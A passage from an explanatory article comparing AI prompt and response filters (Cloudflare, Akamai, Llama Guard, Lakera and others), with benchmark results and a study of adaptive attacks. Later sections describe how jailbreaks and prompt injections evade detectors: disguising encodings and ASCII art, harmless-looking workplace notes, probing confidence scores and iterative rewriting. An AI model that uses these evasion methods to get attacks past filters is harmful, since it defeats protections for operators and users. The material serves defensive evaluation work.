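Cloudflare added Llama Guard 3 to its filter in August 2025. Radwan and Deschamps rejected keyword lists because people can easily avoid the listed words and because lists don't account for context. A list containing "shoot" would flag a customer who needs a lamp for a photo shoot. They also rejected latent Dirichlet allocation, an older statistical method that infers topics from the words in a text but doesn't properly account for their order.

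Llama Guard 3 came with 13 default categories, and Radwan and Deschamps warned that two of them, defamation and elections, depend on current events. The model's training data stops at a fixed date. If a user writes that a politician took bribes, the model may lack the information that a court convicted the politician last week.

Cloudflare changed the categories in October 2026, according to its *WAF Release* (2026). *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories* now lists six: violence and weapons, non-violent crime, sexual content, child safety, hate and discrimination, and self-harm and suicide. It no longer lists defamation, elections, specialised advice, privacy or intellectual property. Neither page names the model, so Cloudflare may have replaced Llama Guard 3 or may have kept it and put a new list in its prompt. Cloudflare's separate AI Gateway product still used Llama Guard 3 in August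 2026, according to the company's *Usage considerations*.

The change can silently disable an existing rule. A rule that blocks `S10`, the old code for hate, remains valid but no longer matches anything, so the operator has to rewrite it with the new name.

The same release notes introduce a field that lists any detectors that failed on a request. This is especially useful for unsafe topics, because that detector's main result is only true or false, and "false" could mean either that the prompt was safe or that nothing checked it. The injection score already has a special value for unscored requests. With the new field, operators can also write a rule for prompts that weren't checked for unsafe topics.

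### Custom topics

A shop may not want its chatbot to answer some harmless questions, such as whether a customer should buy shares. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* says that an operator can define up to 20 topics, each with a label and a short English description. The detector uses zero-shot classification, meaning it sorts text into categories it wasn't trained on. It compares the meaning of the prompt with each description and gives a relevance score from 1 to 99, with lower scores for closer matches.

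The wording of the description makes a large difference, as Cloudflare's own example shows.

| Topic description | "Should I invest my savings in index funds?" | "Our finance team just finished the Q3 report." |
|---|---|---|
| `financial advice` | Match | Match (false alarm) |
| `seeking financial advice` | Match | No match |

The first description names a subject, and both sentences relate to finance. The second description also states what the user wants, and only the first sentence matches it. Cloudflare recommends phrases of three to six words that state the user's intent. It publishes no error rates for custom topics, so an operator should test each description on real messages before blocking anyone.

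Two details could easily mislead an operator. If a description is a list of competitors' names, the detector uses only the first. Cloudflare also calls a threshold of 20 strict for custom topics but 50 strict for prompt injection. Both scores run in the same direction, so a "strict" rule blocks fewer requests for topics and more for injection.

Custom topics work better for banning a few subjects than for keeping a chatbot on one subject. The lamp shop could define the topic "asking about lamps or orders" and block prompts with low relevance to it, but this might also block a customer's reply to the chatbot's question, such as "the second one, please".

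### Harmful prompts and harmful replies

The question about the tiger would pass a filter that checks only prompts, and the customer would receive the advice to steal one. Meta's training data also contains safe prompts with unsafe responses. There are at least 678 of them, because the data has 7,228 safe prompts but only 6,550 safe responses. A shop would probably see a much smaller share of such pairs, because Meta took the prompts from a collection about harmful requests and deliberately generated some cooperative answers to them.

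Some prompts also look harmful but deserve a good answer. A filter that blocks hateful prompts might reject a complaint from a customer who quotes the racist insult a courier used against her. A customer who tells the chatbot that he wants to hurt himself needs a reply even more urgently, and an error message would be among the worst responses.

The original Llama Guard policy deals with that last case by judging the reply. If a user expresses an intention to self-harm, any response that doesn't point to appropriate health resources counts as unsafe, even a supportive one. A prompt-only filter can't check this, but the operator could have it return a prepared message with a helpline number whenever it detects the subject.

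Radwan and Deschamps cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of missing input moderation. Tay began repeating racist messages after users bombarded it with them. Blocking those messages would have helped, and so would checking Tay's posts before they went out. An output check would also catch abuse that no user had provoked.

### Checking a reply as it streams

When a chatbot displays its reply word by word, a filter can hold the text until the reply is complete, which makes the customer wait, or let the text through, in which case it may check the words only after the customer has read them.

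Cloudflare estimates that Llama Guard 3 adds about 500 milliseconds per request in AI Gateway. Suppose the lamp shop's model writes a reply of 300 tokens at 50 tokens a second. Without a filter, the first word appears almost at once. If the filter checks the complete reply, the first word appears after:

300 ÷ 50 + 0.5 = 6.5 seconds

If the filter instead checks batches of 50 tokens, the first batch appears after 1.5 seconds, and the customer can read it while the model generates the rest.

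Zuplo's *Akamai AI Firewall Policy* describes this compromise. Zuplo's gateway, which handles an application's calls to language models, sends replies to Akamai's filter in batches and withholds each batch until it passes. By default, a batch contains five streaming events. If each event carried one token, the 300-token reply would need 60 checks. Running these one after another at half a second each would take 30 seconds, so batches this small need either overlapping checks or a detector much faster than Llama Guard.

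Small batches also give the detector less context. The first steps of a dangerous recipe may look like ordinary cooking, and the customer will have received them before later steps reveal the purpose. A reply that quotes an insult to condemn it may look abusive until the sentence ends. Checking all the text written so far would help with the recipe, but the detector could still misjudge the quoted insult before the rest of the sentence arrives.

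When a later batch fails the check, Zuplo's gateway ends the stream with a notice that a content filter stopped it. It can't send an error status instead, because the browser has already received the status code for success. The shop's developers have to decide what the page does with the partial answer. They can remove it from the screen, but the customer may already have read or copied it.

AI Gateway cannot scan a reply in batches or block it mid-stream. One of its two interfaces holds the whole reply and delivers it in one piece. The other streams the reply to the customer and only logs the verdict, even if the operator has chosen to block that category.

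### Akamai's response scanning compared with Cloudflare's

Akamai, which also runs a large network of reverse proxies, sells a filter called Firewall for AI, a name Cloudflare previously used for its own product. Akamai says its filter detects toxic language, leaked data and other improper responses in a model's output. Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps scans only incoming requests, so a Cloudflare customer who wants to moderate replies needs AI Gateway or another filter.

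| | Akamai Firewall for AI | Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Cloudflare AI Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Akamai's edge, or wherever the application calls it | Reverse proxy | Between the application and the model provider |
| Checks prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks replies for unsafe content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Streamed replies | Inspects them, using a buffer | Not checked | Holds back the whole reply or only logs the verdict |
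| Model | Akamai's own | Not named since October 2026 | Llama Guard 3 8B, as of August 2026 |

Akamai's *Firewall for AI*, a product brief from March 2025, lists three actions: logging, blocking, and modifying a reply to remove or change the unsafe part. Modification could let a customer keep a useful answer that contains one offensive word. However, it can also change the answer's meaning, and the brief doesn't explain how the filter avoids that.

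Akamai also says it protects against hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. This claim needs more evidence than the others because a detector can recognise an insult from the words alone, but it needs a shop's policy to check whether the shop really offers 60-day refunds. Akamai's documentation gives no detection or false-positive rates for any of these categories, so it establishes only that the product checks replies.

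Scanning replies gives the security company more data to protect. According to Akamai's *Responsible use of AI in App & API Protector and related solutions*, the filter processes both sides of the conversation unencrypted and erases the full text after inspection. Akamai obscures personal data in content it identified as an attack and in sample data, then keeps the attack content for 30 days and the samples for up to 90 days. Customers can switch this logging off.

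### Misses and false alarms in TRACE

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 moderation models in August 2026 on prompts, final responses and reasoning traces, the working that some models write before they answer. A trace can be harmful even if the answer isn't. In one example, a model's reasoning listed ways to take a banned item through airport security before the model refused to help. This matters if the application shows the reasoning to users or stores it where others can read it.

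Four models responded to 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe, producing 5,000 complete sets of prompt, reasoning and response. Two of the four models had been altered to stop refusing. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote, and people reviewed cases where no model in the majority could quote valid evidence. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final responses |
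|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |

The average moderation model's F1 was only three points higher than that of a program that flags every reasoning trace. Since 46% of the traces were unsafe, such a program would have a precision of 46%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 63%.

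Models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite errors. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models raised many false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 erred mostly by missing unsafe text. Wu and colleagues report that the latter two had higher precision than detection rates. F1 lies between precision and detection rate, so Llama Guard 3 8B must have missed more than a quarter of the unsafe prompts and more than a third of the unsafe responses. Some of these misses may be disagreements about policy, because TRACE also counts reckless financial or medical suggestions as unsafe.

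The best-balanced models had the following error rates.

| Stage | Model | Unsafe texts missed | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard 8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Final responses | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |

At that last false-positive rate, the lamp shop would block almost 1,500 of every 10,000 harmless replies. Its real rate should be lower, because TRACE's safe responses include refusals that discuss dangerous subjects, which rarely come up in conversations about lamps. Prompts may also have been easier to judge because the unsafe ones came from one dataset and the safe ones from another, so a model could partly rely on differences in style.

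Three of the models explain their verdicts, but their explanations overlapped little with the passages that the annotators had marked as evidence (the best overlap score was 14.9%). An operator reviewing a blocked message should therefore read the message itself, since the explanation may point to the wrong part.

The models did worst when a cipher or another encoding disguised the prompt. On final responses to such prompts, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 fell to 35.2% and Llama Guard 3 8B's to 2.9%. On the prompts themselves, Llama Guard 2 scored 47.5%, far ahead of PolyGuard's 4.6%, but this probably doesn't reflect better understanding, because both ShieldGemma models scored 47.3%. Those two models differ in size but had identical scores at every stage, as they would if both had flagged every text.

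## How well filters perform on fixed tests: the BELLS-O comparison

The scores in the last few sections come from different test sets, and several come from the detectors' own developers, so they are a poor basis for choosing between products. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 filters from 17 developers on the same tests. None of the three researchers sells filters. The comparison includes Lakera Guard, Azure AI Content Safety, Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, but not Cloudflare's or Akamai's products.

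Some of the 33 are specialised filters trained to detect harmful text or attacks. The rest are general language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers told these models to answer 1 if a text was harmful and 0 if it wasn't.

### The test sets

| Task | Harmful or hostile texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderating prompts | 1,100 | 300 |
| Moderating replies | 1,000 | 300 |
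| Detecting jailbreaks (four datasets) | 17,104 | 1,945 |
| Detecting prompt injection (two datasets) | 462 | 1,766 |

The moderation texts cover 11 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to plagiarism, and include only clear cases. BELLS-O's own jailbreak dataset consists of 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, disguised with 13 techniques. Six techniques change how the request looks, using encodings, rare languages, structured data, ASCII art, broken-up words or nonsense suffixes. Five place it in a scenario, such as role-play, a claim of authority, a hypothetical case, social pressure or a story within a story. The last two put it among harmless questions and answers. A harmless request still counts as harmless when disguised, so a filter has to judge the request itself rather than the disguise.

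An early run showed that a test can favour a filter related to the model that wrote its prompts. A small Mistral model detected 97% of the harmful prompts, some of which an altered Mistral model had written. After the researchers had other models paraphrase those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much.

### Content moderation

The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate. Delay and cost are for prompts checked one at a time.

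| System | Type | Prompts | Replies | Delay | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% / 0.0% | 95.8% / 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% / 0.3% | 94.6% / 0.2% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% / 20.3% | 93.9% / 14.0% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% / 0.3% | 95.4% / 0.0% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
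| OpenAI's moderation service | Specialised | 74.1% / 2.3% | 69.9% / 0.7% | 0.34 s | Free |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% / 0.0% | 91.3% / 0.0% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% / 2.0% | 82.3% / 2.7% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Specialised | 52.9% / 1.7% | Not reported | Not measured | Not measured |

The best specialised filters and the best general models showed no statistically significant difference in performance. Moderation suits small models because the categories of harm are fairly stable, so a developer can train a model on examples of each. The main reason to prefer a specialised filter for moderation is speed.

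A filter's average detection rate can hide large differences between categories of harm. Azure's service caught at least 88% of the prompts about hate, sexual content, self-harm and harm to minors, but only 7% of those about hacking and 13% of those about invading privacy. It seems to cover fewer kinds of harm than the benchmark does, though its results come from a single run. Llama Guard 4 caught 86% of the hacking prompts but only 42% of the hate speech. Developers should therefore compare filters on the categories that matter most for their application, which will differ between a forum for teenagers and a coding assistant.

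Settings also affect the results. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which counts as harmful in the table. If an operator let those prompts through, Qwen3Guard's detection rate would drop to 82.3%. A longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on prompts from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

| System | Type | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless texts flagged, jailbreak sets | Injections detected | Harmless texts flagged, injection sets |
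|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% |
| PIGuard | Specialised | 73% | 59% | 92% | 0.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Specialised | 52% | 31% | 58% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86% | 13% | 53% | 2% |

General models did best on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard detected slightly more of them but also flagged four in five harmless requests disguised in the same ways. Waibl and colleagues conclude that specialised detectors react to the form of an attack, whereas a general model can often work out the disguised request.

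Prompt Guard 2's results partly reflect a disagreement about what to detect. If someone wraps a question about gardening in an attempt to override the model's instructions, flagging it is correct under Meta's definition but a false positive under the benchmark's. Meta's definition also explains some of the misses. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69% of the jailbreaks that used a scenario, but none of those in an encoding or ASCII art, which contain no visible override wording.

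The false-positive rates for jailbreaks would probably be much lower at a real shop, since few customers disguise their questions. One of the three datasets behind these rates also contains a single harmless sentence wrapped in 836 ways. Lakera Guard's 20.3% false-positive rate on undisguised prompts is more worrying, because those prompts resemble what customers type.

Seventeen of the 19 systems tested on jailbreaks caught less than half of those that used ASCII art. The other two, PIGuard and LLM Guard, caught at least 90% but also flagged at least 88% of the harmless ASCII art, so they had apparently learned to detect the drawing style. Among the general models, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-5.2 but also detected fewer jailbreaks.

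Lakera Guard and PIGuard did much better on prompt injection than every general model. The general models were at a disadvantage because their instruction was about harm, and many injections are harmless in themselves. GPT-5.2 caught 96% of the injections in one dataset and 37% in the other, where many of the injected instructions would do little harm. An instruction that described injection might have narrowed the gap.

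Prompt Guard 2 had an even larger gap between the two datasets, detecting 93% and 23% of injections. Both rates were lower than its rate on Meta's own benchmark. Both injection datasets are public, so some developers may also have trained their detectors on them.

### Delay and cost

The typical specialised filter was about five times as fast at moderation as the typical general model. Part of that lead arose because BELLS-O ran many specialised filters locally, with no network delay. Among services reached over a network, the specialised ones were about three times as fast.

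Cost depends more on traffic than on the type of filter. At a million prompts a day and the benchmark's prices, moderating with GPT-5.2 would cost about $490 a day. Qwen3Guard would cost about $130 a day if it checked prompts one by one, or $4 in processor time if it checked them in large batches. With batching, a prompt must wait for the rest of its batch, which is fine for reviewing logs but awkward in a live chat.

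GPT-5.2 would cost about $5 a day for the lamp shop's 10,000 daily messages. Renting the graphics processor used for the batches would cost $36 a day, most of it for idle time. A large general model may therefore be cheaper for a small shop than running a specialised filter on its own hardware.

### Attacks the benchmark leaves out

BELLS-O excludes attacks optimised against a target, in which a program keeps changing a prompt until a particular chatbot complies. Waibl and colleagues excluded them because such prompts depend on the chatbot used to find them, and the benchmark tests filters without a chatbot. It also excludes multi-turn attacks, agents, borderline requests and live traffic.

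*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap by testing existing filters on prompts optimised against three older chatbots with weak safety training. Llama Guard 4, checking both prompts and replies, caught between 49% and 67% of the attacks from PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another. The first version of Prompt Guard caught only about a third of the PAIR attacks but every attack from two other methods, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz. Prompts built on a template keep much the same meaning, as Chang and colleagues explain for AutoDAN, whereas PAIR produces more varied text.

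These results still come from a static test, because the attacks were optimised against the chatbots, not the filters. An adaptive attacker would also change the prompt in response to the filter.

### A million prompts a day

At the lamp shop, false alarms outnumbered the attacks detected. The same can happen with a more accurate filter if attacks are rarer. Suppose a site receives a million prompts a day, 1 in 1,000 of them hostile, and its filter detects 95% of the hostile ones.

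| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 950 | 950 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 950 ÷ 10,940 ≈ 9% | 950 ÷ 1,949 ≈ 49% |

Detecting more attacks would barely improve precision, since even a filter that caught all 1,000 would have a precision of 9% at the higher false-positive rate. To reach 90% precision while detecting 95% of attacks, a filter could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 9,500 harmless prompts.

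Real detectors behave the same way. In *PIDS-Bench*, one detector's precision fell from 89% to 7% when the number of harmless prompts per injection rose from nine to 999. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.88 that would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of agent runs were attacks. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of a set of difficult harmless ones, so precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic.

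Researchers therefore often report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses 1%, but sets each detector's threshold using the same harmless texts it tests them on. This makes the detectors look better than they would in use, because an operator has to choose the threshold before the traffic arrives.

BELLS-O has too few harmless prompts to show whether a filter's false-positive rate is low enough for a busy site. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. At a million prompts a day, that range means between zero and about 13,000 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

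### Blocking, challenging or logging

With a false-positive rate of 1%, blocking every flagged prompt would block more than ten harmless prompts for each attack stopped. If the errors are independent, a customer who sends five messages would have about a 5% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that the first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. It argues that no model provider would be keen to deploy a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

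A challenge delays a harmless customer by a few seconds rather than denying them an answer, so an operator can tolerate more false alarms than with blocking. But it mainly stops automated programs, and a person typing an injection can pass it.

Logging doesn't inconvenience customers, but someone has to read the log. At one minute per entry, 10,940 alarms would take 182 hours, a full day's work for about 23 people. The lower false-positive rate would reduce this to about 32 hours. A team that can't spare the time could read a random sample or start with the entries with the worst scores.

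The operator could also send only the flagged prompts to a slower general model. At the price above, GPT-5.2 could check all 10,940 for about $5 a day, and about 99% of customers would notice no extra delay. If the second check kept 90% of the true alarms and removed 90% of the false ones, precision would rise from 9% to 46%, but the system would miss 95 more attacks. The second check might not remove that many false alarms, because harmless prompts that confuse one filter may also confuse another.

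Acceptable precision depends on the action at stake. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests that a callback before a large money transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. It also recommends concentrating checks on valuable decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. If 1 in 20 refund requests at the lamp shop were hostile, the filter with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 83% on those requests. The shop could hold flagged refunds for staff to review and only log other suspicious messages.

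### From test sets to live traffic

These calculations assume that a filter performs as well on a site's own traffic as in a test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) checked this assumption for classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. In the usual test, the classifier is trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. One classifier tested this way had an AUC of 0.996. Its AUC was 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn, trained the classifier on the others, and tested it on the one held out.

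The usual test is easier because a classifier can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts. If no business email in the training data contains an attack, the classifier can score well on the test by treating business emails as harmless, but that shortcut fails when an attacker hides an injection in one. Fomin found that 28% to 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples didn't close the gap.

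Scores can also become outdated. Waibl and colleagues compared their moderation results with those from a run about six months earlier. Most had changed by less than two percentage points, but Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on prompts had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because the vendor had updated it. An operator who relies on a hosted filter should repeat a small test regularly.

Biswas found no sign that the attacks detectors miss are less likely to work than the ones they catch. For two widely used detectors, 39% to 44% of the missed attacks succeeded against the models behind the detectors, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught attacks.

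### Estimating errors without reading prompts

Privacy rules and contracts often forbid staff from reading live prompts to check a filter's decisions, and some also forbid analysis by another model. The Microsoft study *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, October 2026) looks for a way to estimate errors under these restrictions.

The first test covered three open filters on 13 public datasets, which together contain harmless text, harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract information. The table gives averages over the datasets. Its last column shows how often GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether the filter had made the right decision.

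| Filter | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Filter's decisions correct | GPT-5.4's judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 49% | 6% | 69% | 83% |

Qwen3Guard missed 5% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 11%. The most likely reason for the difference is that five of the 13 datasets consist of indirect injections or attempts to extract information, which filters built for harmful content aren't meant to catch. An operator who relied on such a filter for general protection would get results closer to the worse figures.

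Faulkner and colleagues estimate a filter's errors with a second model, the "correctness model", which takes a text and the filter's decision and predicts whether the decision was right. They prepare it with labelled public data, then test it on an unseen dataset that stands in for private traffic. The most accurate version was GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples. Smaller models trained for the task were cheaper but less accurate.

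GPT-5.4, the correctness model, is in effect a second filter, because when it judges a "harmless" verdict to be wrong, it classifies the prompt as harmful. Its higher accuracy therefore shows mainly that a large general model classified these texts better than the three filters did. An operator could use it directly as the filter if the cost and delay were acceptable.

For the strictest privacy rules, the researchers replace each text with a fingerprint. They remove personal data with Presidio, convert the text into 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, keep only each number's sign, and add random noise. This removes so much information that the predictions were hardly better than assuming the filter was always right, with changes in accuracy ranging from −0.5 to +3 percentage points.

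The method also cannot reliably estimate a filter's overall error rate. The smaller models give a probability that each decision is correct, but even in the best case these probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. They are more useful for ranking decisions: an operator could accept the highest-scoring 24% to 36% with an error rate of at most 10%, and send the rest to a stronger filter.

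Ranking the filter's decisions by how trustworthy they are could be especially helpful for finding missed attacks. In the example of a million prompts a day, the filter lets through about 989,000 prompts, 50 of which are attacks, so someone reading them at random would find about one attack in every 20,000. If a ranking placed half of those attacks among the least trustworthy 1% of decisions to let a prompt through, a reviewer with permission to read those prompts would find about one in every 400.

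## How filters fare against attackers who adapt: the test of twelve defences

The BELLS-O comparison was a static test, but an adaptive attacker rewrites a blocked message and tries again. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, published a test of twelve defences against adaptive attackers. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

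### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

| Kind of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text that reminds the model of its real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Detectors | Check text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71–94% |
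| Secret checks | Run a hidden test that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

The percentages can't be used to rank the four groups, because the defences faced different benchmarks and different attacks. The researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence.

All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which words to change, so they need a copy of the model. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for texts that score well. Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier texts, without training it further. The fourth kind relies on people, more than 500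 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues gave the automated attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to test whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. That effort matters a lot for a lamp shop, since few people would use days of computer time to get a free lamp.

### The four detectors

PIGuard, Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial service from Google. Each detector protected an agent in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark Meta used to test LlamaFirewall. The search attack had up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

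| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts before success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The median excludes scenarios where the attack never succeeded, and the Protect AI figures also exclude some attacks that couldn't work for technical reasons.

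PIGuard stopped every attack in the static test, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 71% of the scenarios. PIGuard still did much better than the other three, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one. Prompt Guard hardly interfered with ordinary tasks, but it only lowered the attacker's success rate from 100% to 94%.

The results also depend on the model behind the detector. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time without a detector, so adding one could not have improved its result on a static test. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of the scenarios against GPT-5 Mini alone, 75% with Prompt Guard, and 49% with PIGuard.

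Many of the successful attack texts resembled routine workplace notes and contained no obvious harm or attempt to override instructions. Under Meta's definition, Prompt Guard 2 should label such notes benign. A stricter detector would catch more of them but would also flag genuine notes from colleagues. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they block unsophisticated attackers and are easy to add.

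### What an attacker can learn from a public website

After each attempt, the search attack received the detector's verdict and also its confidence score, which the lamp shop's customers don't see. If a new wording lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.90, the attacker has made progress, even though the filter still blocks the message. A website that returns the same short refusal every time doesn't reveal that progress.

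If an operator blocks messages with the worst scores and sends a challenge for those in the middle, an attacker can tell which band a message fell into. An attacker can also download Prompt Guard, see the full score for any number of drafts, and send the shop only those that pass. This should work less well if the shop has retrained the detector on its own messages. It is also harder with Cloudflare's detector, which isn't available for download.

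Keeping a defence's design secret offers limited protection. MELON tries to detect injections by running an agent a second time with a different task and comparing the two runs. The search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any information about how it works, and in 95% with a description of it.

The attacks also depended little on the large budget. Against the four detectors, the median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 21 and 46 attempts, and most searches made little progress after 100 to 200. A determined person could send that many messages by hand.

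The contest gives better evidence about attackers who can't see a confidence score. Participants typed injections into a web page and didn't know which model they faced or that a defence might be present. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because several hundred might try a scenario and only one had to succeed. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

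Participants could also see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which a shop's chat window wouldn't normally display. The contest therefore shows that people can beat these defences without a detector's score, but not how often they would succeed if they could see only the chatbot's replies. Someone who plants a malicious lamp review doesn't see even those replies, unless they open the chat themselves and ask about the lamp.

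### Many attempts with a small chance of success

In the contest, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded against agents protected by Prompt Guard, depending on the model. Even a rate near the bottom of that range gives a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

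For an attacker with a 2% chance per attempt:

- 10 attempts: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%
- 100 attempts: 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts below 5%, the filter would have to reduce *p* to about 0.05%, or one attempt in 2,000. A filter that stops 98% of hostile messages may be enough against people who try once, but it won't stop someone who keeps trying.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the attacker's chances can be better or worse than the formula predicts. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked message is useless, and slightly reworded versions will often fail too. The 2% may also be an average over very different attackers. If 2% of attackers always succeed and the rest never do, an attacker chosen at random still has only a 2% chance after 100 attempts.

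On the other hand, attackers learn from their failures, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. Once somebody finds a message that gets a refund from the lamp shop, they can also reuse it or share it, and it may keep working until the shop changes its defences.

### Adapted injections in web pages

*BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, measures how quickly an attacker can improve. An AI browser encountered most of its injections on live websites over the previous year. The test used 1,024 of its tasks and seven agents. If the original injection failed, one language model examined the agent's run to find out why, and another rewrote the injection. The attacker had 64 attempts at each task, including the original.

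The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of the tasks, depending on the agent. After adaptation, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five. Getting an agent to change something in the application, such as its files or messages, was harder than getting it to give a bad answer. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that required such a change succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those that aimed only to change the answer. At the lamp shop, an attacker might therefore find it easier to make the chatbot give out a fraudster's telephone number than issue a refund.

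The researchers repeated the test on one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a detector that checked each page before the agent read it. They had trained this detector on other injections from the same collection, and it blocked 94.5% of the pages that contained the original injections. The agent received a notice in place of each blocked page.

| | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
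| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

These figures show both departures from independence. With the detector in place, the first attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time. If every later attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have won 10% of the tasks within eight attempts. It actually won 60%, because it learned from each failure. If later attempts had then kept succeeding at the average rate of those eight, the attacker would have won more than 99.9% of the tasks within 64 attempts. It won only 84%, presumably because the remaining tasks were harder.

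Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 got past the detector. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task. The user may not notice a successful attack. In 182 of the 194 cases where an attack changed something in the application, the agent also finished the user's task.

### What rate limits and bans change

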